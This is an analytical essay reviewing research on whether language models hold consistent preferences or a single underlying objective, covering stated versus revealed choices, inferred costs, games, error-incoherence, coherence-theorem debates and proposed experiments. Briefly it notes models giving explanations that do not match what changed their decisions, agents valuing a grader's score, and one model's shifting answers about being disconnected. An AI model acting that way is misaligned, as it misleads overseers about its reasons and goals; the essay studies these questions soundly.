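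The link may be less specific than the researchers' term "leisure" suggests. One artificial question, about what makes fungi so special, resembles the requests to explain a concept that were also popular, so the models may simply favour open questions on familiar subjects. A model's favourite activity also seems to depend on what the setting makes possible. When the models had a terminal and web access, their free behaviour changed, with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tending to make mathematical images while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news.

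### General principles and particular cases

Other studies compare what models say they value with hypothetical decisions that are closer to those people might ask them to make.

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, asked models 23 general questions and then tested the same principles in concrete scenarios. The probability that a model followed the principle it had endorsed changed by an average of 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. They left out Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which usually stayed neutral on the general questions but chose in the scenarios.

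Not every such change is an inconsistency. In one example, GPT-4.1 answers that sacrificing one life to save five is acceptable, and it chooses to have a self-driving car swerve into one person to save five, but not into two. Someone who thinks that killing is worse than letting die, but not infinitely worse, could give all three answers. For example, if they count one death by swerving as three deaths by inaction, swerving into one person counts as 3 deaths, which is fewer than the 5 it prevents, while swerving into two counts as 6, which is more.

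GPT-4.1's choices between partners are harder to defend. When it plays a man called Peter, it chooses a very attractive partner over one with average looks and a higher income. When it plays a woman called Kate with the same looks and income as Peter, it makes the opposite choice. It explains Kate's choice by compatibility and does not mention her sex, the only relevant difference between the two prompts, so its stated reason is a poor guide to what changed the decision. But both prompts assign the model a character, so the example shows how GPT-4.1 portrays men and women rather than what it prefers itself.

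### Costs inferred from medical decisions

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) examine decisions that depend on both beliefs and values. They give a model information about a patient and ask how likely a particular illness is. In a separate conversation, the model diagnoses the illness, rules it out or defers the decision. The researchers then look for the penalties for a false alarm, a missed illness and a deferral that best explain the model's choices.

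Suppose these losses are 1, 4 and 0.5. The table shows the expected loss of each decision. In each row, the model should choose the decision with the lowest expected loss.

| Probability of illness | Diagnose it | Rule it out | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.5 |

If the model's stated preferences make a missed illness ten times as bad as a false alarm, they conflict with these decisions. When the probability of illness is 10 per cent, ruling it out would have an expected loss of 1.0, so the model should defer.

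Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 (with high and minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on heart disease, diabetes, and fever and crying in children. They describe the models' consistency as substantial but imperfect, while Wang and colleagues call it only moderate. All the models struggled to describe the costs that explained their decisions, and to adopt different costs when a user specified them. The inferred costs predicted decisions substantially better than the costs the models stated.

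A model can get a high consistency score for uninteresting reasons, because the researchers check its decisions against costs that they fitted to those same decisions. A model that deferred every time would score perfectly, since a very low cost of deferral would explain all its choices. The conflict between stated and inferred costs is more informative because it shows that a model can describe its values incorrectly even when its decisions follow a fairly regular pattern.

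### From questionnaires to games

A similar gap appears in an October 2026 paper by Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. They gave Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B 15 tests with one-off decisions, most of them adapted from research on people. In three games with scripted partners, the models could also contribute to a common fund, help to prevent a shared loss, or draw on a limited resource.

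The researchers fitted the same kind of utility function to both sets of choices. It includes a weight a for the partner's payoff relative to the model's own, with 0 for complete selfishness and 0.5 for equal concern. In the first game, each token a player contributes returns r tokens to that player and s to the partner, where r is less than 1 but r + s is more than 1. Leaving aside inequality and the environment, contributing one token changes the player's utility in proportion to

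(1 − a)(r − 1) + as.

With r = 0.6 and s = 0.7, the result is 0.15 for a player with equal concern, who should contribute everything, and −0.4 for a selfish player, who should contribute nothing.

When the prompt assigned no character, all three models showed roughly equal concern in the one-off tests. In the games, their concern for the partner was close to zero, and they gave much less weight to the environment in most games. This gap between the tests and the games remained in the final round, when there was no future to plan for, so poor planning alone cannot explain it.

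We can't tell from this result which set of preferences is real. The tokens in both settings were imaginary, and the rules of a game may lead a model to treat its own tokens as the score. Each game was also described in only one way, and different wording might have made the models more generous.

Behaviour in one game nevertheless helped predict behaviour in another. The researchers gave the models characters with known priorities, fitted a statistical model to one game and used it to predict choices in the next. Its predictions were usually at least as accurate as those based on an ideal player who acted on the assigned priorities. Some of this stability may come from the characters, because the same instructions applied in every game. The stability was also limited, as characters told to care only about the environment gave it a weight of 0.99 in the game about shared losses but only 0.42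 in the one about a limited resource.

### Long tasks and larger models

An agent with a stable goal should pursue it through a long task, and any mistakes it makes because of that goal should point in a consistent direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, test whether models' errors have such a direction. They repeat the same task at least 30 times and divide the error into two parts:

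error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the systematic part of the error, and variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next. The researchers call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

Suppose a question has four possible answers. A model that always picks the same wrong one has an error-incoherence of 0. A model that picks the right answer 40 per cent of the time and each wrong one 20 per cent of the time has a total error of 1.2 on the Brier score, one of the measures in the study. Of that total, 0.48 is systematic and 0.72 is random, so the model's error-incoherence is 60 per cent.

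The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen 3 family on science questions, software engineering and questions about AI safety. Errors were more random on tasks where the models reasoned longer or took more actions. The greater difficulty of these tasks does not fully explain the pattern, because longer attempts at the same task also had more random errors than shorter ones, with similar accuracy. Longer reasoning may not be the cause, since a model may reason for longer when it has no settled answer.

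One of the safety questions was about the model itself being disconnected. Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every attempt. A model with a firm preference about being disconnected would probably answer more consistently.

Larger Qwen 3 models made errors that were less random on easy questions and more random on the hardest, although the second trend is noisy. A model's error-incoherence, the random share of its error, can rise even as its behaviour becomes less erratic. If the model in the example improved until it was right 80 per cent of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly, the random part of its error would fall from 0.72 to 0.35. Its error-incoherence would still rise from 60 to 87 per cent, because the systematic part would fall even faster.

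Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results support this for the errors they measured, but they measured errors against targets they chose, such as the correct answer or a program that passes its tests. A model can fail in different ways on two attempts while pursuing the same goal. The experiments also used models from 2025 and did not compare their behaviour on long tasks with their fitted utilities. The finding that larger models make more random errors on hard questions therefore does not contradict the finding that capable models choose more consistently between tasks.

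Models' choices, effort and long-run conduct are only partly consistent with each other. Their choices between tasks are somewhat related to what they write freely, but their rankings of world outcomes have no detectable effect on how well they work. This may be because the two experiments measure different kinds of preference. Wang and colleagues ask what the model would rather do next, while Zhou and Ackerman offer changes in the world that would happen after the task. A model could have stable preferences about its own activities without trying to bring about any particular state of the world.

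## Would consistent trade-offs between subgoals show one objective?

Even if a model's exchange rates stayed the same in every wording of the question, and the model acted on them, it might not have a single underlying objective. Such an objective would be the one end for which the model values everything it trades off, as a shopkeeper may value low rent, good stock and advertising for the sake of profit. Some writers on AI safety argue that capable agents are bound to end up with consistent preferences. Their critics reply that an agent can have perfectly consistent preferences and no goal.

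### From money pumps to capable agents

The argument for expecting consistency starts from the money pump, which *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) presents as a way to show that cyclic preferences are irrational. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Yudkowsky, 2017) applies the same reasoning to advanced AI. An agent that pays for a series of trades that returns it to where it started is following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. A capable agent should notice such losses and stop incurring them, since it could presumably spot any flaw of this kind that less intelligent humans could. On this argument, its preferences should look like those of an expected-utility maximiser.

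People with cyclic preferences rarely lose much money by trading in circles, because they stop once they see the pattern. A capable agent could do the same. It could therefore avoid these losses without a settled ranking of all its options, so the argument from such losses needs further support.

### Coherence without a goal

Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepts that a very capable agent will look like an expected-utility maximiser, but denies that this implies a goal. His reason is that any behaviour at all maximises some utility function. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the agent's next action, and define

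U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

We can describe any agent as maximising a utility function that gives it 1 at every step for doing what it actually does, and less for doing anything else. This includes a robot that constantly twitches and an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with "A". Neither has a goal in the ordinary sense, yet nobody can exploit either of them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* similarly argues that any history of behaviour is compatible with coherence, because the agent might rank that history above all others.

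Shah still expects that an agent with an explicit internal utility function would usually pursue goals, because such a function would have to be fairly simple. He also leaves open whether people will build goal-directed systems for other reasons.

Ronny Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, considers the argument sound but thinks it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that coherence arguments may count against behaviour that they don't rule out. A twitching robot is coherent, but few ways of building a capable system would produce one. If a developer grades an agent on its results, an agent that wastes steps going in circles will get worse grades, even if it prefers to circle, so training will tend to remove the habit.

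This makes consistent preferences over results more likely, at least where training grades results. But such training rewards agreement with the grader, and an agent can agree perfectly with a grader that scores three separate things without having a single goal underlying all three.

The argument depends on an earlier claim, that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley (2023) denies that any theorem establishes this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that preferences which satisfy four axioms have a utility function, but not that an agent which violates an axiom will lose anything. Money-pump arguments need extra assumptions about how the agent acts on its preferences to reach that conclusion.

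Thornley mainly disputes completeness. Suppose an agent prefers a program with ten flaws to the same program with eleven, but doesn't rank either against a very different program. It might swap the ten-flaw program for the different one, then swap that for the eleven-flaw program, and end up worse off. It can avoid this sure loss and still have incomplete preferences if it never accepts anything worse than an option it has already given up. In the discussion of Thornley's post, one critic objected that Thornley would need more compelling arguments against completeness and against other ways of establishing the result.

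Forcing an agent to choose hides gaps in its preferences, so researchers who convert its answers into an exchange rate will get a single number even where the agent has only a range. For example, an agent might accept five style warnings to pass one more test and refuse to accept twelve, but have no settled preference about the numbers in between.

### Why a good fit still carries information

Even if any behaviour maximises some utility function, a good fit is still informative when researchers fix the outcomes in advance. In the study by Mazeika and colleagues, about 1,000 fitted numbers have to account for choices between 124,750 pairs of outcomes. There are roughly 10¹¹³⁴ ways to rank 500 outcomes without ties, but roughly 10³⁷⁵⁵³ possible sets of majority choices for all the pairs, so choices without any common order would practically never match a ranking. The researchers put only about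 9,000 of the pairs to a model, but that is still about nine comparisons for every fitted number.

A utility function would fit any set of answers if the outcomes could be defined differently for each question. Suppose "a kayak when the alternative is a horse" counted as a different outcome from "a kayak when the alternative is a parrot". Each of the 124,750 pairs would then contain two outcomes that appear in no other pair, so no two answers could conflict. Shah's construction allows the same freedom because it lets utility depend on the whole history. He notes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem can be more interesting when the outcomes are states of the world at a particular time.

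The triviality charge therefore fails against the surveys, although a good fit still doesn't reveal what put the outcomes in that order.

### Three exchange rates and the product rule

Exchange rates allow a stricter test than order does. Consider an agent that improves computer programs and cares about three things: how many tests a program passes, how many seconds it takes to run, and how many warnings it triggers for untidy style. If each has a fixed weight, the agent's utility is

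U = aT − bS − cW,

where T is the number of tests passed, S the run time in seconds and W the number of warnings. Each exchange rate is a ratio of two weights. One test is worth a/b seconds, one second is worth b/c warnings, and one test is worth a/c warnings. Because

(a/b) × (b/c) = a/c,

the rate between tests and warnings must be the product of the other two.

Suppose researchers find that the agent accepts up to 4 extra seconds for one more passed test, and up to 2 extra warnings to save one second. One test must then be worth 8 warnings. If they find that the agent accepts only 3 warnings for a test, no fixed weights fit all three rates, and anyone who knows the rates can offer the agent a series of trades that it accepts but that returns it to where it started.

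| Offer that the agent accepts | Tests | Seconds | Warnings | Its limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail one more test to remove 4 warnings | −1 | 0 | −4 | at least 3 warnings removed |
| Run 3 seconds longer to pass one more test | +1 | +3 | 0 | at most 4 seconds |
| Add 5 warnings to save 3 seconds | 0 | −3 | +5 | at most 6 warnings |
| Result of one round | 0 | 0 | +1 | |

After each round, the program passes as many tests as before and runs as fast, but has one more warning.

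The rule becomes harder to satisfy as the number of subgoals grows. Three subgoals allow one check, while ten have 45 exchange rates, of which only nine can vary freely, leaving 36 checks. An agent that passed them all would have very stable weights.

But researchers have to measure each rate from separate choices. If they calculate every rate from the same fixed weights in one fitted utility function, the rates will obey the product rule automatically, even if the agent's answers do not. All the comparisons should also start from the same program. An agent may give up much more to avoid an extra warning in a program with no warnings than in one that already has fifty. One test could then be worth 3 warnings in the first program and 8 in the second without contradiction.

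### Four sources of the same rates

Suppose the agent passes, with one test worth 4 seconds or 8 warnings and one second worth 2 warnings. It could have acquired these rates in at least four ways:

- All three subgoals serve one end. The agent wants to keep the user's costs down, and estimates that a failed test costs $8, a second of run time $2 and a warning $1.
- The agent copied fixed weights from a grader. During training, the grader gave 8 points for each passed test and deducted 2 for each second and 1 for each warning, and the agent learned to care about each in that proportion.
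- The agent learned opinions from text. Programmers write a great deal about what matters in code, and a model that learned from their discussions could reproduce the importance they usually attach to each thing.
- The agent follows a rule tied to one context. The instructions for this project set the weights, and the agent applies them there and nowhere else.

The weights are the same in all four cases, so researchers could not identify the source by collecting more choices between tests, seconds and warnings in the same project.

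The agent has a single objective, in the sense that matters here, only if it values the parts for the sake of something else. Calling the weighted sum an objective would only rename the good fit. If the agent wants a high score from the grader, that is its single goal, and it should lose interest in warnings once it learns that the grader no longer counts them. If it only learned the weights, it will keep avoiding warnings even when they don't lower its score.

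### When a rule replaces the trade-off

Some orderly choices involve no trade-off at all. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 3.1 Pro choose hotel rooms on behalf of a user. Each model faced 240 pairs of rooms, which differed in view, floor, minibar, access to the hotel club and other features, and cost between 1,600 and 3,200 Hong Kong dollars a night. The researchers fitted a utility function to the choices and calculated the model's willingness to pay for each feature, meaning the rise in price that would exactly cancel its benefit:

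willingness to pay = utility of the feature / utility lost per extra dollar.

If a harbour view adds 0.5 to utility and each extra dollar subtracts 1/300, for example, the view is worth HK$150.

When the prompt described the user as a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible, Gemini 3.1 Pro always chose the cheapest room. The researchers could not estimate any exchange rates, because no amount of comfort outweighed a difference in price. Yet its choices were consistent, and a utility function that counts only price would predict them. The other two models chose the cheapest room more than 95 per cent of the time.

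Gemini took the cheapest room every time, which Reusens and colleagues describe as following a rule. A trade-off could also explain this, because rooms that differed in price differed by at least HK$400. A model that valued all the extras together at less than HK$400 would have made the same choices. Offering a harbour view for an extra HK$10 would help to tell the two explanations apart.

At the other extreme, the prompt described a business traveller whose company paid for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. The table shows Gemini's willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars, next to figures from an earlier study of hotel guests.

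| Feature | No information about the user | Business traveller | Human guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour view | 264 | 17,106 | 771 |
| Hotel club | 849 | 92,562 | 437 |
| Better minibar | 165 | 19,057 | 226 |
| Smartphone | 128 | 16,840 | 164 |
| Refundable booking | 439 | 11,609 | 122 |

The figure of HK$92,562 means that price had almost no influence on Gemini's choice. It cannot be the price at which Gemini would refuse the club, because no room cost more than HK$3,200. When the prompt also included three earlier choices of the more expensive room, Gemini favoured higher prices, as if a high price were itself a desirable feature.

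Such changes are not evidence against a single objective. An agent whose only goal was to satisfy the user should economise for the student and spend freely for the business traveller. The figures in the table rise by factors ranging from 26 for the refundable booking to 131 for the smartphone, whereas they would all rise by the same factor if the agent only cared less about money. The smaller rise for the refundable booking, which is also the smallest for GPT-4o, makes sense because a refund matters less to someone whose company is paying. But the prompts explicitly asked for economy or for comfort, so a model that simply obeyed them could behave in much the same way.

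The room descriptions had effects that are harder to connect with any goal. When the researchers removed the mention of breakfast and evening cocktails from the description of the club, willingness to pay for it fell by almost half in all three models. Adding a sentence about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled the value of the view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two. Some change is reasonable, since free breakfast makes a club worth more and a sunset makes a view more attractive. But if the user would get the same room either way, a hotel could raise the room's value to the model just by writing a longer description.

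### Making one subgoal useless

Researchers can test whether a subgoal serves an end by arranging for it to stop serving that end. In the coding example, they could tell the agent that a reliable tool will remove every style warning before anyone reads or runs the program. If the agent avoids warnings only to keep the user's costs down, it should no longer give up anything to avoid them.

The predictions can also be numerical. Suppose there is only a 50 per cent chance that the tool will run. The expected cost of a warning then falls from $1 to 50 cents, so one test should be worth 16 warnings instead of 8, and one second should be worth 4 warnings instead of 2. One test should still be worth 4 seconds, because the tool affects neither.

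The agent should put less value on avoiding warnings wherever the tool makes them harmless, even where no instruction suggests it. An agent told to ignore style can comply without treating style as a means to any end. A better experiment would be to mention the tool once, in the project's documentation, and then observe decisions that don't refer to it, such as which of two files the agent repairs first or how it divides its time between tidying code and fixing faults.

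An agent with copied weights would keep avoiding warnings, since the weights don't depend on what the warnings are for. An agent that followed a local rule would change its behavior only if the rule covered this case. Opinions copied from text are harder to rule out, because programmers often say that style doesn't matter in a program they will soon throw away, and a model could repeat this without having any goal. The researchers should therefore choose an unfamiliar reason for the warnings to be useless, such as a fault that makes the style checker flag lines at random.

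An agent that fails the test might still have one end, because it might not realise that the tool makes warnings harmless. The researchers should ask it separately what effect a warning will have. If it says a warning will have no effect but still sacrifices run time to avoid warnings, it does not avoid them only to limit the user's costs.

This test goes further than the Markov process test because it changes what the agent knows and checks whether its choices change to match. But passing it would show only that the agent uses warnings as a means to some other goal. To identify that goal, researchers would have to test the possible goals separately. They could make warnings bad for the user but irrelevant to the grader's score, and then the reverse.

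### Retraining one rate

Researchers could also change one exchange rate by training and see which others move. Suppose they train the agent on choices between tests and warnings until it accepts 16 warnings for a test instead of 8. If no other rate changes, the agent breaks the product rule, because the other two rates still multiply to 8 (4 × 2). That would suggest the agent has a separate habit for each comparison.

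If the agent stores one weight for each subgoal, at least one other rate has to change. Warnings may count for half as much as before, so one second is worth 4 warnings, or tests may count for twice as much, so one test is worth 8 seconds. Either change would restore the product rule without any training on the comparison that changed.

A shared end and copied weights could both lead to this result. To tell them apart, the researchers would need to test another subgoal that serves the end in the same way as tidy code, such as clear variable names. If the agent has inferred from the training that nobody will maintain the program, it should care less about names as well, whereas copied weights would give it no reason to. Opinions from text could produce a wider shift, because the new answers may resemble those of a programmer in a hurry, who would also neglect names. The researchers could detect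 this wider shift by checking opinions unrelated to maintenance, such as which programming language is best.

A training experiment by Mazeika and colleagues provides partial evidence. They wanted to replace the preferences of Llama 3.1 8B with those of a citizen assembly, a group of randomly selected people who deliberate on public questions. They simulated the assembly by having Llama 3.3 70B play six citizens for each question. Each citizen had an age, occupation, income and other details from US census data, and was equally likely to be a Democrat or a Republican.

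The citizens' votes set the target probabilities, so if four of the six chose an outcome, Llama 3.1 8B learned to choose it two-thirds of the time. After training on 10,196 questions, the model agreed with the assembly's majority on 90.6 per cent of 2,550 test questions, up from 73.2 per cent. Its answers on policy proposals also became less politically biased.

The test questions drew on the same 373 outcomes as the training questions. Each outcome appeared in about 55 training questions on average, so the model had many chances to learn where the assembly ranked it. The improvement on new pairs suggests that training changed how the model ranked outcomes, which makes it unlikely that the model learned a separate habit for every comparison. The result fits very well with the model having copied the assembly's weights on the outcomes. Llama 3.1 8B acquired an orderly set of preferences by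 imitating the answers of simulated citizens, and nothing in the procedure gave those preferences a common goal.

Mazeika and colleagues also found that the model's open-ended answers named the option with the highest utility 30.0 per cent of the time after training, compared with 36.6 per cent before. They infer that the model largely continues to use its utilities. The match would persist if the new preferences had spread from lettered choices to free answers, but also if training had left the top option unchanged in most of these questions. A better measure would include only the questions where the top option changed, and count how often the free answer changed with it.

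The experiment changed thousands of answers at once, so it cannot show what happens to the other rates when researchers retrain only one. It also trained the model on examples, whereas reinforcement learning rewards an agent for what it achieves. An agent trained by reinforcement learning would be particularly suitable for testing a change to one rate, because its developers know exactly how the grader weighs passing tests, run time and style. They could measure all the rates, change one weight, continue training, and then measure the rates again.

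### Rates in unrelated tasks

If an agent has a single objective, its exchange rates between subgoals should change from one task to another whenever the usefulness of those subgoals changes. Suppose the agent moves to a program that people run ten times as often. Each second of run time now costs the user $20 instead of $2, while the costs of failed tests and warnings stay the same. One test should now be worth 0.4 seconds instead of 4, and one second should be worth 20 warnings instead of 2. Both rates change because people run the program more often, which doesn't affect the rate between tests and warnings, so one test should still be worth 8 warnings.

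An agent with copied weights would keep the old rates of 4, 2 and 8 even here, so rates that stay constant when they should change are evidence against a single end. The two explanations are easiest to tell apart in tasks unlike those in training. If the agent still gives up 4 seconds for one test in a program that has to respond within a tenth of a second, it is probably applying weights it learned elsewhere.

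Researchers could also apply the product rule across two quite different jobs, such as repairing a program and editing a report. Suppose the agent will spend ten minutes of the user's time to pass one more test, and ten minutes to correct five typing errors. If it values both for the user's sake, it should be willing to trade one passed test for five corrected errors when asked directly. If it instead follows a separate rule for each job, those rules set no exchange rate between the jobs, so its direct answer would match only by coincidence.

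The table summarises what each source of the rates predicts.

| Source of the rates | If warnings become useless | If researchers retrain one rate | In an unrelated task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One end | Their value falls wherever the reason applies | Other rates adjust, along with subgoals that serve the end in the same way | Rates follow usefulness, and trades between tasks agree |
| Copied weights | Their value stays the same | Other rates adjust, but subgoals outside the grader's list do not | Old weights persist even where they make little sense |
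| Opinions from text | Their value falls where people commonly say it should | Other opinions of the same kind of speaker may shift | Rates follow what people usually write about the task |
| A rule for one context | Their value changes only if the rule covers the case | The effect stays within that context | The rates disappear |

Real agents may combine several of these sources. A model could learn from text that tidy code matters, have a grader strengthen that opinion, and also understand that tidy code saves the user money. It might then value its warnings half as much when they become useless. This would be evidence that the trade-off rate depends partly on an end, and the size of the drop would indicate how much.

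### One objective that looks inconsistent

An agent with a single objective can also fail the product rule. One reason is noise, whose effect is easiest to see with logarithms, because the rule then becomes a sum:

ln 4 + ln 2 = ln 8.

A measured rate of 3 instead of 8 is a discrepancy of ln(8/3), or about 0.98, on a log scale. Suppose the logarithm of each rate has a standard error of 0.2, or about 22 per cent of the rate itself. If the three errors are independent, the standard error of the discrepancy is 0.2 × √3, or about 0.35. The discrepancy is almost three times as large, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With a standard error of 0.5 for each rate, the discrepancy would be only slightly larger than its own standard error, and chance could easily explain it. Errors of that size are realistic, given how far a change of wording moved GPT-4o's exchange rates between lives.

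Changing beliefs can have the same effect without any noise. Suppose the coding agent cares only about the user's costs and starts with the estimates above: $8 for each failed test, $2 for each second and $1 for each warning. Researchers first find that it accepts 4 seconds to avoid a failed test, and then that it accepts 2 warnings to save a second. Before the last comparison, the agent reads more of the program and discovers that the tests largely duplicate one another, so failing one costs only $3. It now accepts just 3 warnings to avoid a failed test. These are the same rates that seemed to rule out fixed weights, yet the agent has cared only about the user's costs throughout.

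If a model answers from several points of view, the mixture of orderings can also break the rule. To distinguish this from a change in beliefs, researchers would have to give the agent the same information before every comparison and ask it each time how much a failed test, a second and a warning would each harm the user. If the estimates change along with the exchange rates, one objective remains a good explanation. But the researchers have to measure these beliefs independently of the choices, because if they could assume whatever beliefs fit the choices, a single objective would fit any set of exchange rates. The claim that the agent had one would then be as uninformative as the twitching robot's utility function.
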